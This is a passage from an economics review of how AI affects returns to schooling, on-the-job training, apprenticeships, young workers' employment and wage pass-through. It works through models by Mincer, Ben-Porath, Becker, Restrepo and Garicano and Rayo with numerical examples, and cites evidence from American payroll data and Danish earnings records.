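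When AI can do a whole job, pay no longer adjusts to cover the cost of training. Suppose a high school graduate earns $40,000 and the interest rate is 10 percent. By Mincer's schooling equation, a job that needs four years of college has to pay about $59,700 to make up for the years without wages. If an agent can do the whole job for $45,000 a year, no employer will pay a person more than that. In Mincer's 1958 model, fewer people would then train for the job, and the shortage of graduates would push their pay back up. Here, firms rent more agents instead, so pay stays at $45,000 and graduates don't recover their investment, even though they know as much as before.

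The limit applies only to skills that AI fully replaces, and it depends on what sets the price of AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model, that price is whatever an agent could earn working alone. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, instead look at the labour needed to build AI. They divide workers into three groups by role rather than by years of schooling:

- replaceable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, whose work AI can also do
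- builders, such as machine learning engineers, whom firms need to make AI but also employ elsewhere
- other workers, such as doctors and teachers, who use AI but neither build it nor lose their work to it

Outside the AI industry, a unit of AI does exactly the same work as a unit of replaceable labour, so the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. As AI becomes cheaper to produce, their wage falls with it. Builders gain because the AI industry competes with other employers for them.

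Suppose the three groups are the same size and matter equally in production, and that making AI uses builders and replaceable workers in equal shares. While AI is spreading, builders then earn (A/2)² times as much as replaceable workers, where A is the productivity of the AI industry. Firms start using AI when A reaches 2, and when A reaches 3.46, AI does all the replaceable work outside the AI industry. The table shows wages between those two points.

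| | Before AI | When AI has taken over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.10 | +10% |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 0.33 | 0.18 | −45% |
| Wage of builders | 0.33 | 0.55 | +65% |
| Wage of other workers | 0.33 | 0.37 | +10% |

After that point, all three wages grow with output, and builders keep earning three times as much as replaceable workers. This happens only because replaceable workers can find work in the AI industry. If they could not, their wage would keep falling as AI improved.

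In Jackson and Kanik's model, turning replaceable workers into builders doesn't change the wage ratio between the two groups while AI is spreading, whereas in the race between education and technology, training more graduates narrows the pay gap. Having more builders lowers their pay, which makes AI cheaper and so lowers replaceable workers' pay by the same proportion. Retraining still helps the people who switch, but because it makes builders more plentiful, firms start to use AI, and finish replacing workers with it, at a lower level of AI productivity.

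Two assumptions affect how much to trust the numbers. First, the model's AI is made entirely from labour, whereas real AI also needs chips and electricity, whose cost may limit how far its price can fall. Second, this version of the model assumes a competitive market for AI. When Jackson and Kanik let one company control the market, that company charges more, firms adopt less AI, and replaceable workers' wages fall less.

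### When computing power can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) goes further and assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottlenecks are energy production and science, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. He shows that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

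Suppose output is the square root of the product of research and care, and both are bottlenecks. Computers do the research, producing one unit per unit of computing power. A hundred people each provide one unit of care. The table compares wages if only people can ever provide care with wages if 25 units of computing power can replace one carer.

| Computing power | Output, only people can care | Wage | Output, computers can also care | Wage |
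|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 2.50 | 500 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 1,250 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50.00 | 100,250 | 2.50 |

At first, more computing power raises the carers' wage, because research is plentiful and care is scarce. Once the wage reaches 2.50, using 25 units of computing power costs the same as hiring a carer. After that, the wage stays at 2.50 while output grows two-hundredfold, and almost all the extra income goes to the owners of computers.

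The carers' wage depends on when computers become able to provide care. If they can already do so when the wage reaches 2.50, the wage levels off smoothly. If the software arrives only when computing power has reached 10,000, the wage drops from 5.00 to 2.50 at once. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in this kind of transition, because some workers earn large premiums for tasks that machines can't do yet while others have just lost theirs.

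In the long run, relative wages depend on how much computing power it takes to reproduce each person's work. If a bookkeeper's hour takes 5 units and a plumber's takes 20, the plumber earns four times as much, however long each of them trained. Mincer's r would then measure how much harder schooling makes a person's work to reproduce by machine, and it could be zero or negative. (Restrepo counts the energy needed for physical work as part of computing power.)

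He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could do better by producing among themselves as they used to. Some workers can still lose, though. In the example from Jackson and Kanik's model, total wages rise by 10 percent while those of replaceable workers fall by 45 percent. The proof also assumes that nothing besides skill and computing power is scarce. If AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, workers might not be able to afford to produce the old way.

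Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up, but not when. Agents complete about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks at one leading AI company, so the first three rows of the table are more relevant to current wages than the last.

### What could keep human work well paid

One reply is that the tasks machines cannot do become scarce, so people who can do them earn more. The first wage column of the care example shows this, and there is good evidence for it where machines take over part of a job. Accounting clerks' pay rose as computers took over their routine work, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI-written code and human review are strong complements. But inventory clerks' pay fell, because many more people could do what was left of their job. In Restrepo's model, the scarcity ends when machines can do the last essential task, but this has not yet been tested in any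 occupation.

Another reply is that people value human work for itself. Customers might always prefer a human therapist, however good the software. Restrepo assumes that more computing power can overcome such a preference, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. The example is persuasive for medicine but much less so for live music. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price, his limit on wages would not apply to that work. Pay could still stay low if many displaced workers moved into the remaining human jobs.

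There is little evidence on this preference for human work. In the Alibaba experiment, customers gave much lower ratings to chats that an AI agent handled, but the agent could not solve some of their problems, so the ratings may reflect poor service. A study in which customers paid more for human work of the same quality would be stronger evidence.

The best-supported reply for now is that agents need skilled supervisors. METR's staff rejected all the evaluations that models designed, and in Anthropic's data novices succeeded with a coding agent about half as often as users with some command of the task. But this evidence is about current agents, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

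Supervising AI agents also favours a small group. In Ide and Talamàs's model, agents need less supervision as they improve, so a person who can solve everything supervises 3.5 agents that solve 42.5 percent of cases, or 13 agents that solve 85 percent. Only people who know more than the agents can supervise them, and there are fewer such people as the agents improve. Supervision therefore protects the pay of some experts but widens the gap between them and everyone else.

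## How learning and training respond

Most models of AI and wages take people's skills as given. In human capital theory, people choose their skills, so a change in what the market pays for a skill changes how much of it they acquire. That response can undo part of a technology's first effect on pay gaps, but it takes time and depends on somebody paying for the training.

### Learning over a career

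In Ben-Porath's 1967 model, people split each year's working time between earning and learning. Learning adds to their skill, but each extra hour of it in the same year adds less than the one before. They choose the split that gives them the highest lifetime earnings. Write p for the price of a unit of skill, meaning what it earns in a year of full-time work, and N for the number of years a person has left to work. Ignoring the wear and tear on old skills, the best choice satisfies

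**p₀ = k × [p₁/(1 + i) + p₂/(1 + i)² + … + p_N/(1 + i)^N]**

The left side is the pay that a person gives up by using a unit of skill to learn for a year instead of working. The right side is what the learning earns back, where k is the new skill that the last bit of learning produces and i is the interest rate. People add learning time until k falls enough to make the two sides equal. Someone with few working years left has fewer terms in the sum on the right, so they stop sooner.

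If the price of the skill halves today and stays there, the cost and benefit of learning both halve, so the best amount of learning does not change. Expected changes in the price do matter, because they change the benefit of learning but not its cost today. Suppose a worker earning $30 an hour is considering 100 hours of unpaid study that would raise their output by 1 percent. The study costs $3,000 in lost pay and brings in $600 a year, or $6,000 over ten years before interest. If the price has already halved for good, the cost is $1,500 and the gain is $3,000, so the study is just as worthwhile. If the worker expects the price to fall by 60 percent next year, the cost is still $3,000 but the gain is only $2,400. An expected fall in pay because of AI can therefore discourage learning more than a pay cut that has already happened.

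In 1998 James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber extended Ben-Porath's model of learning to a whole economy in which college and high school skills have separate prices. In their model, when technology raises the price of college skill, the pay gap between college and high school workers widens at first because the number of graduates cannot change quickly. People who expect the price to keep rising also train more, which lowers their current pay and raises it later, so measured wages can temporarily diverge from skill prices. The gap then narrows as more young people choose college.

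In the race model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.62, a 16 log point rise in the relative demand for graduates widens the pay gap by about 10 log points. If new cohorts then raise the relative supply of graduates by 12 log points, the gap narrows over decades to about 2.5 log points above where it started.

*The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar model to the pay of American men from 1940 to 2020. At the end of that period, college-educated men earned 1.9 times as much as other men. The model implies that the ratio would have been between 3 and 3.5 if neither schooling choices nor skill prices had adjusted. Because this comparison removes both adjustments at once, it does not show the effect of schooling choices alone. The model also attributes most of the changes in the pay gap to differences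 in the skills of successive generations, with the relative price of college labour hardly changing. The race model explains much the same history by a change in that price.

AI seems to have lowered the return to schooling. The wage gap between graduates and other workers should therefore narrow first, then fewer people should go to college, and the resulting shortage of graduates should restore part of the premium. For example, if the pay increase a student expects from a degree falls from 50 to 40 percent, Mincer's schooling equation puts the return on four years of college at 8.4 percent a year, down from 10.1. A student who can borrow at 6 percent would still go, but one who has to borrow at 9 percent would not. The first people to forgo college would then be those who face high borrowing rates, which are a poor basis for selecting graduates.

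A year of college also costs students more in forgone wages than it did in 2022, because real pay for non-graduates has grown since then.

Students have to guess what their skills will pay decades ahead, and the current pay gap is a poor guide. In 1980, older college-educated men earned 45 percent more than other men their age. Fonseca and colleagues show that the college-educated men who started work that year went on to earn 75 percent more by the same stage. Students who judged college by the 1980 gap therefore underestimated its payoff. If AI keeps lowering the price of the skills colleges teach, students who rely on today's gap could overestimate it.

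### What people would choose to learn

AI can make a skill easier to teach while lowering what employers pay for it. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that divides students' time between two skills, such as coding and negotiation. AI helps more with teaching the first skill and also replaces more of the work that uses it. A "naive" school accounts for the better teaching but assumes pay for both skills won't change, while an "informed" school anticipates the new pay.

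In a simple example, each skill grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and both skills earn $1 a unit at first, so the school splits the time equally between them. AI then makes coding lessons 50 percent more productive and halves the pay for coding.

| School | Time on coding | Coding skill | Negotiation skill | Value at the new pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old timetable | 50% | 1.06 | 0.71 | $1.24 |
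| Naive | 69% | 1.25 | 0.55 | $1.18 |
| Informed | 36% | 0.90 | 0.80 | $1.25 |

The naive school's students learn the most coding and earn the least. They would do better even at a school that ignored AI when planning its timetable. Peterson proves that the gap between the naive and informed timetables grows as AI spreads, but his finding that the informed school cuts coding depends on assuming that the fall in pay outweighs the better teaching. If pay for coding fell by a fifth instead of half in the example, the informed school would raise coding to 59 percent of the timetable, still below the naive school's 69 percent.

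There is only thin evidence that the skills AI can help teach are also the ones it can replace at work. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach a range of skills, and used language models to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them. Across 90 skills, the two rankings were moderately correlated (0.38). Educators expected AI to help least with qualities such as perseverance. The sample is tiny, and both rankings are opinions about the future.

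Students also choose their own majors, and they can see what last year's graduates earn. The working paper *Graduating into Disruption* found a drop in earnings for new graduates of the most exposed majors. It scores each major by the jobs its graduates typically took before language models spread, so the score does not depend on how its graduates reacted to AI. Most of these graduates had chosen their subject before anyone could observe the drop, so the results show what the choice cost them in earnings. Enrolment data would be needed to tell whether later students are avoiding the same majors.

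*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong 2026) gives a rule for choosing which skills to learn. It separates skill that people can learn from text, such as law or statistics, from skill that comes only from first-hand experience, such as sensing that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not. As in Ben-Porath's model, a person has a limited lifetime budget of learning, and divides it so that the last hour spent on each kind of skill earns the same. AI learns from records, so Wong sets its first-hand skill to zero.

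Having none of one skill stops the AI from producing anything only when the two skills are complements. Suppose a task weights the skills equally, and the AI has 10 of the text-based skill and none of the other, while a person has 2 of each. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, the AI produces (½√10)² = 2.5 and the person produces 2, so the AI takes the task. Wong describes a customer-service call this way, with a correct answer making up for a lack of sympathy. At an elasticity of 0.5, the AI produces nothing, however high its text-based skill, and the person still produces 2. Delivering a cancer diagnosis is a task of this kind.

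In Wong's main simulation, real pay for first-hand skill rises to 4.5 times its level before AI. Pay for text-based skill falls 6 percent, then rises to 3.3 times its old level, because people still need it alongside first-hand skill, as doctors need medical knowledge as well as bedside manner. People spend less time on text-based learning early in the transition and return to it later. The 4.5 figure ranges from 2.6 to 15 depending on how much work Wong reserves for people. If that work relied mostly on text-based skill, pay for text-based skill would be 36 percent higher than pay for first-hand skill.

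The assumption of zero is also questionable. The customer-support assistant seems to have learned some tacit knowledge from chat transcripts, so at least part of what people learn on the job leaves a record. Wong cites the consulting task that people did worse with GPT-4 in 2023, but one old model's failure cannot establish a permanent limit.

His comparison of occupations is more useful to a student. Across 746 occupations, jobs that involve more dealing with people tend to have higher AI exposure scores, mainly because complex professional work tends to involve both. Nurses and primary-school teachers fall in the same high-exposure group as office clerks and paralegals. Anyone who chose a career by exposure score alone would treat nursing and paralegal work as about equally risky.

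### Who pays for training

Experienced workers learned much of what makes them valuable in their first few jobs. Becker argued that who pays for this training depends on where else the skill is useful. Specific training, such as learning a firm's own filing system, is useful only in that firm, so firm and worker can share the cost and the gain. General training is just as useful in other firms. A firm that paid for it would have to match rivals' offers afterwards and would never get its money back, so workers pay for it by accepting low wages while they learn.

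Suppose a beginner could earn $36,000 a year in a job that teaches nothing. At an accounting firm, the beginner's routine work is worth $45,000 a year, but seniors spend $20,000 worth of time teaching, so the firm can pay $25,000. After two years the beginner produces $70,000 a year, and any firm would pay that much. The beginner gives up $11,000 a year for two years, then earns $34,000 a year more than the other job would have paid.

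If AI does nearly all the routine work, the beginner adds only $5,000, and the firm breaks even only if the wage is minus $15,000. For a beginner with savings, the job might still be a good investment, since it costs $51,000 a year for two years and pays for itself within three. But few 22-year-olds can afford to pay an employer, and banks do not lend against future expertise. If the firm paid $20,000 instead, it would lose $35,000 a year with no way to recover it, so the job disappears even though the training is worth more than it costs.

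*The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes how law firms have made this bargain work. They bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which covers the associate's salary and keeps them at the firm long enough to learn the rest of the job.

Garicano and Luis Rayo had already modelled why such apprenticeships last so long in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In their model, a novice with no money can leave at any time and use what they have learned. The expert therefore teaches slowly, so that the novice always has more to gain by staying, and keeps everything the novice produces in the meantime.

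The arithmetic is short if output is proportional to knowledge. Suppose a fully trained graduate produces X a year, training lasts T years, and people discount the future at 20 percent a year. On the first day, the prospect of graduating is worth the same as producing X × e^(−0.2T) a year straight away. That is the most the expert can teach at the start, because a novice who knew more would leave. Output then grows by 20 percent a year, which exactly offsets discounting, so each year of training is worth the same to the expert in today's money:

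**profit = T × X × e^(−0.2T)**

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free work but forces the novice to start with less knowledge. The expert's profit is highest when the apprenticeship, T, lasts 5 years. The novice then starts at X/e, or 37 percent of a graduate's output X, where e is about 2.718.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models an AI that takes over everything a novice below some level of knowledge could do and may also raise what a graduate can produce. The effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. The novice can still start at 37 percent of the graduate's output, because AI has not yet reached that level. If the ratio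 is below e, the novice has to start at a higher level, which leaves the expert less to teach and less time to be paid for it.

The table applies the formula, assuming that AI does everything below its level for free and that a novice's work above that level counts in full.

| Graduate's output a year | Output level AI has reached | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's profit, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
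| $300,000 | none | | 5.0 | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | $520,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | $405,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | $228,000 |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | $1,104,000 |

A firm that spends $450,000 to hire and supervise each trainee stops taking trainees somewhere between the third row and the fourth. It would keep taking them in the last row, where AI doubles what graduates can do and training becomes more profitable than ever. The damage begins when the ratio falls below e, though a ratio just below e does little harm, as the third row shows. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for any profession. The formula also leaves out novices' pay, although junior lawyers earn good salaries.

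In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, governments could subsidise training, or universities could teach students to perform above the level of AI alone. Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs for certain training, according to Garicano's essay. Without such help, wage gaps would widen, because the remaining training places would tend to go to people whose families can support them and a shortage of new experts would raise the pay of existing ones.

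### Who learns from whom

A trainee's later skill also depends on who teaches them. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025, revised June 2026) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert, absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge and reaches the same skill level in the next generation. Novices would accept lower wages to work for the best experts, but wages cannot fall below zero, so the top experts have more applicants than places.

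In a simple example, an economy has eight novices and four experts with skills of 100, 80, 60 and 40. Each expert can run one project, which needs four novices and yields output equal to the expert's skill. The best two experts hire all the novices, so total output is 180, and the novices who learn from them form a next generation with an average skill of 90. If AI then does half the junior work, a project needs only two novices. All four experts can run projects, and total output rises to 280. But half the novices now learn from the two weaker experts, so the next generation's average skill falls to 70.

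Automation does harm in this example by moving novices away from the best teachers. Every novice still has a job, so the harm would not appear in employment figures. It disappears if AI also lets each expert run two projects at once, because the best two experts again train everyone and the average stays at 90. With three projects each, the best expert trains six of the eight novices and the average rises to 95. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, though he notes that nobody has tracked where displaced juniors go.

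According to Ide, AI agents in a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar can replace people's own effort to learn, which erodes the stock of knowledge that everyone shares.

### Young workers' jobs since 2022

If firms are giving up on trainees, they should be hiring fewer young people in the jobs that AI can do. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. The August 2026 edition covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026.

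AI has not caused widespread job losses in these data. Employment in the sample grew by 6 percent after November 2022, and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

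The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, as the training models predict, because a firm has no reason to dismiss juniors it has already trained. The change in employment also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic's usage data separate conversations in which a person hands a task to the model from those in which the model helps the person do it. Employment fell by about 10 percent among 22- to 25-year-olds for each standard deviation of the first kind of use, and rose by about 2 percent among 41- to 49-year-olds for each standard deviation of the second kind.

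The last of the six findings is that base pay has hardly moved. Real starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, whereas Azar and colleagues found lower starting wages in highly exposed occupations. ADP's base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which may explain some of the disagreement. Steady pay and falling employment are consistent with wages that cannot drop far enough to make a trainee worth hiring, but employers are slow to cut pay for many other reasons.

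Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their checks show why. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The rest began around the time ChatGPT appeared and continued after interest rates had peaked, so a simple return to normal cannot explain it.

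Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 percent to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But if AI does harm by replacing what colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percent in the ADP data but 2 percent in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 percent. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

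Two other American studies also find declines among young workers. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed note, find that AI exposure is associated with falling employment only among younger workers and has had only a slight effect on overall unemployment. Fewer young people are moving directly into work from outside the labour force, a group that includes students. According to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, the note's main figure is that the share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative drop of about 5 percent. This is much smaller than the payroll estimate, though the two measure different things. Using government records, Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds that hiring of early-career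 workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, but some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

These young people lose little if they find other work that teaches as much, but otherwise they miss the years in which pay normally rises fastest. Ide cites research from before generative AI in which a weak job market at the start of a career had lasting effects on earnings.

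### Whether using AI slows learning

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does their work. In Ben-Porath's model, learning takes time away from work, but in most real jobs people also learn by working, which takes no extra time. AI can increase how much people learn from an hour of study (k in the equation above), but it can also remove the practice they used to get on the job.

Experiments in schools have found both effects. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates taught with active-learning methods. The tutor made students work through each step themselves. The researchers tested students right after the lesson, so the advantage might have faded later. Peterson's review cites trials in mathematics and English, in rich and poor countries, with gains sometimes equal to one or two years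 of ordinary schooling.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4 tools with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but when the students later sat an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

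Adults learning a work skill show a similar pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand, and they were not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations scored much higher than those who let it write the code. Medical educators call it "never-skilling" when trainees rely on AI from the start and never acquire the skill.

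The customer-support study is the best workplace evidence that workers can learn from AI. When the assistant went offline, workers who had used it for long enough still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had read its suggestions and typed or edited their own replies, which is closer to the hints than to the finished answers. Programmers who hand a whole task to an agent get much less of this practice.

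These experiments last from an hour to a few months, but pay rises steeply over a decade of experience. They also cannot show what happens to people who have never worked without AI. According to an essay published by Brookings, today's productivity gains come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed. A novice who uses AI to produce as much as a veteran may be learning the veteran's skill or only relying on the tool, and an employer cannot tell which from this year's output.

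## Who uses AI and whether higher output reaches pay

In the experiments, researchers chose who got an AI tool and measured what people produced. In ordinary workplaces, workers and employers decide who uses it, and workers who produce more don't necessarily earn more. Simple applications of human capital theory ignore both issues because they assume that everyone in a job has the same tools and that pay equals marginal product.

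### Who uses AI at work

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs by May 2026. Other surveys give somewhat lower figures for late 2025. New York Fed economists, on the blog Liberty Street Economics, put the share at 39 percent in November.

AI use at work rises steeply with education and income. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that in December 2024 nearly half of American workers with graduate degrees used AI at work, compared with 37 percent of college graduates and roughly 20 percent of people with less schooling. About 20 percent of workers earning under $50,000 used it, compared with nearly 50 percent of those earning over $200,000. A survey by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy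 group, and the polling firm Ipsos found that half of workers without a degree who earned under $50,000 never used AI at work, while 80 percent of college graduates used it at least occasionally.

More educated users are also more likely to report that AI helps them. According to Census Bureau figures in AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?*, 52 percent of users with a bachelor's degree felt AI made them more productive, compared with 31 percent of users with only a high school diploma. Most experiments found larger gains for weaker performers, but they compared people doing the same task. The Census figures compare people in different jobs, many of which have few tasks AI can help with.

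Bick and colleagues show how much AI use varies by occupation. They asked people which of the main tasks in their occupation they did with AI, and compared the answers with the predictions of a well-known exposure score. The table gives some of the largest gaps.

| Occupation | Workers using AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | 55% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
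| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists | 8% | 54% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than the score predicts. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures, confidential data and weak incentives limit this use, whereas executives and teachers have more freedom to choose how they work. Fewer than a third of American customer service representatives use AI, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some of the clearest gains for novices in customer support.

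These gaps also affect how to read studies that sort occupations by exposure. Of the six scores that Bick and colleagues tested, the index by Felten and colleagues explains the most variation in AI use across occupations, but only 53 percent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used this index to study the returns to schooling and experience.

Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether a worker uses AI, so people in the same occupation also differ a lot. Among people doing the same task, Bick and colleagues found that age, education, race and sex explained almost none of the remaining differences in AI use, although some people consistently used AI for more of their tasks than others did. This is compatible with a poll in the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*, which found that junior and senior lawyers, accountants and software developers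 used AI at similar rates.

Experience with AI may explain some of the variation. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier applied it to 0.43 more tasks (the average worker does 4.7). Keen users may have started earlier, so Bick and colleagues ran a second test and found that workers whose other tasks commonly involve AI were more likely to use it for a given task. If learning to use AI for one task makes the next one easier, early users could stay ahead for some time.

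### When the more skilled adopt first

Suppose less skilled workers earn $20 an hour and more skilled workers earn $40. An AI tool raises output by 20 percent for its less skilled users and 12 percent for its more skilled users, and pay rises by the same percentage as output. The table shows average pay in each group as the tool spreads.

| Less skilled workers using it | More skilled workers using it | Average pay, less skilled | Average pay, more skilled | Ratio |
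|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $20.00 | $40.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 50% | $20.80 | $42.40 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 80% | $22.00 | $43.84 | 1.99 |
| 100% | 100% | $24.00 | $44.80 | 1.87 |

In the second row, a fifth of less skilled workers use the tool and gain 20 percent, which raises their group's average pay by 4 percent. Half of more skilled workers use it and gain 12 percent, which raises their group's average by 6 percent. The pay gap between the groups widens because the more skilled are 2.5 times as likely to use the tool, while less skilled users gain only 1.67 times as much from it. The gap narrows once most people in both groups use the tool. The tool also creates a new gap of 18 log points between less skilled workers who use it and equally skilled colleagues who do not.

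The same arithmetic applies to the experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues. With AI available, test scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated one. If people had instead used AI at the rates Hartley and colleagues found for Americans in 2024, 20 percent for those without a degree and 37 percent for college graduates, the average gains would have been 0.25 and 0.31. The gap between the groups would then have grown from 0.55 to 0.61 standard deviations. This calculation is rough because it combines two countries and assumes that people who choose to use AI gain as much as those who received it in an experiment. Althoff and Reichardt's simulation is consistent with this result, since wage gaps narrowed less once adopting AI had a cost.

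Employers can change who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 41 percent of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work when their employer did nothing to promote it. The share was 93 percent where the employer encouraged its use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found that women trailed men in chatbot use by about 12 percentage points where employers did not encourage it and by 5 points where they did.

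### What happened to pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard also have the best evidence on whether people earn more once they use AI, because they linked survey answers to monthly earnings records. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations, including accounting, teaching, customer support and software development. They compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation.

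AI users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged AI use and 4 percent if not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the difference did not grow afterwards. Economists found a similar pattern with computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work earned more, but four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that people who used a pencil at work did too. Better-paid workers were more likely to have jobs that involved either tool.

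The 2025 version of the Danish study, with earnings up to June 2024, ruled out average effects on pay larger than 1 percent. The latest version extends the records to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2 percent. Both estimates are close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users, early adopters or people who said AI saved them more than an hour on the days they used it. They found no significant effect in any single occupation either, though those estimates are less precise.

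The 2025 version estimates pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker's pay, at 3 to 7 percent. Users said AI saved them 2.8 percent of their working time on average. At a pass-through of 5 percent, that saving would raise the pay of someone earning $40 an hour by about 6 cents an hour.

That estimate of pass-through is much less certain than the finding that pay barely changed. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated it by comparing how much time people said they saved with how much they said AI had changed their earnings, and people may misjudge both. Earnings records alone can't determine pass-through. If time savings average 2.8 percent and the pay effect is at most 2 percent, pass-through could still be as high as about 70 percent. People who save more than an hour, over an eighth of a normal working day, got no raise either, which is stronger evidence that pass-through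 is low.

Even before AI, only a small share of changes in productivity reached workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Swedish study in which 26 percent of changes in a worker's own productivity reached pay, compared with 10 percent of changes in the firm's productivity. Earlier estimates of the share for firm productivity ranged from 5 to 15 percent.

Among Danish AI users, only those who changed occupation had clearly faster pay growth. Their earnings rose 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. Many moved into IT support or office work, which require no licence. AI may have helped them do jobs they previously lacked the skills for, as models of easier entry predict. However, people often change jobs to get a raise, and the comparison group included everybody in work, most of whom had stayed in the same occupation. It would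 be better to compare AI users who changed occupation with non-users who also did.

### Why pay may not follow output

In Becker's theory, the effect of a productivity gain on pay, like the effect of training, depends on whether the worker could take the gain to another employer. Someone who has learned to work faster with a public chatbot could do the same elsewhere, so in a competitive market their pay should rise by the full amount. A gain that depends on the firm's own AI system should not raise pay at all. The Danish workers reported the opposite, with more of the gain reaching their pay where employers encouraged AI. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people who use AI on their own initiative are in a poor position to ask for a raise, especially if their managers have not endorsed the tool.

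Employers also have some power to set wages, because workers don't all leave when another firm pays slightly more. To hire one more person, such an employer has to offer a higher wage, and usually has to pay it to its current staff as well. It therefore stops hiring while the marginal product is still above the wage. If a one percent higher wage brings in ε percent more workers, the most profitable wage is

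**wage = marginal product × ε / (1 + ε)**

Azar and colleagues estimate that a one percent higher wage reduces the rate at which workers leave by 2.27 percent on average. A common rule of thumb doubles this figure because higher pay also attracts new workers. That makes ε about 4.5 and pay about 82 percent of marginal product, so a worker whose marginal product is $50 an hour would earn about $41.

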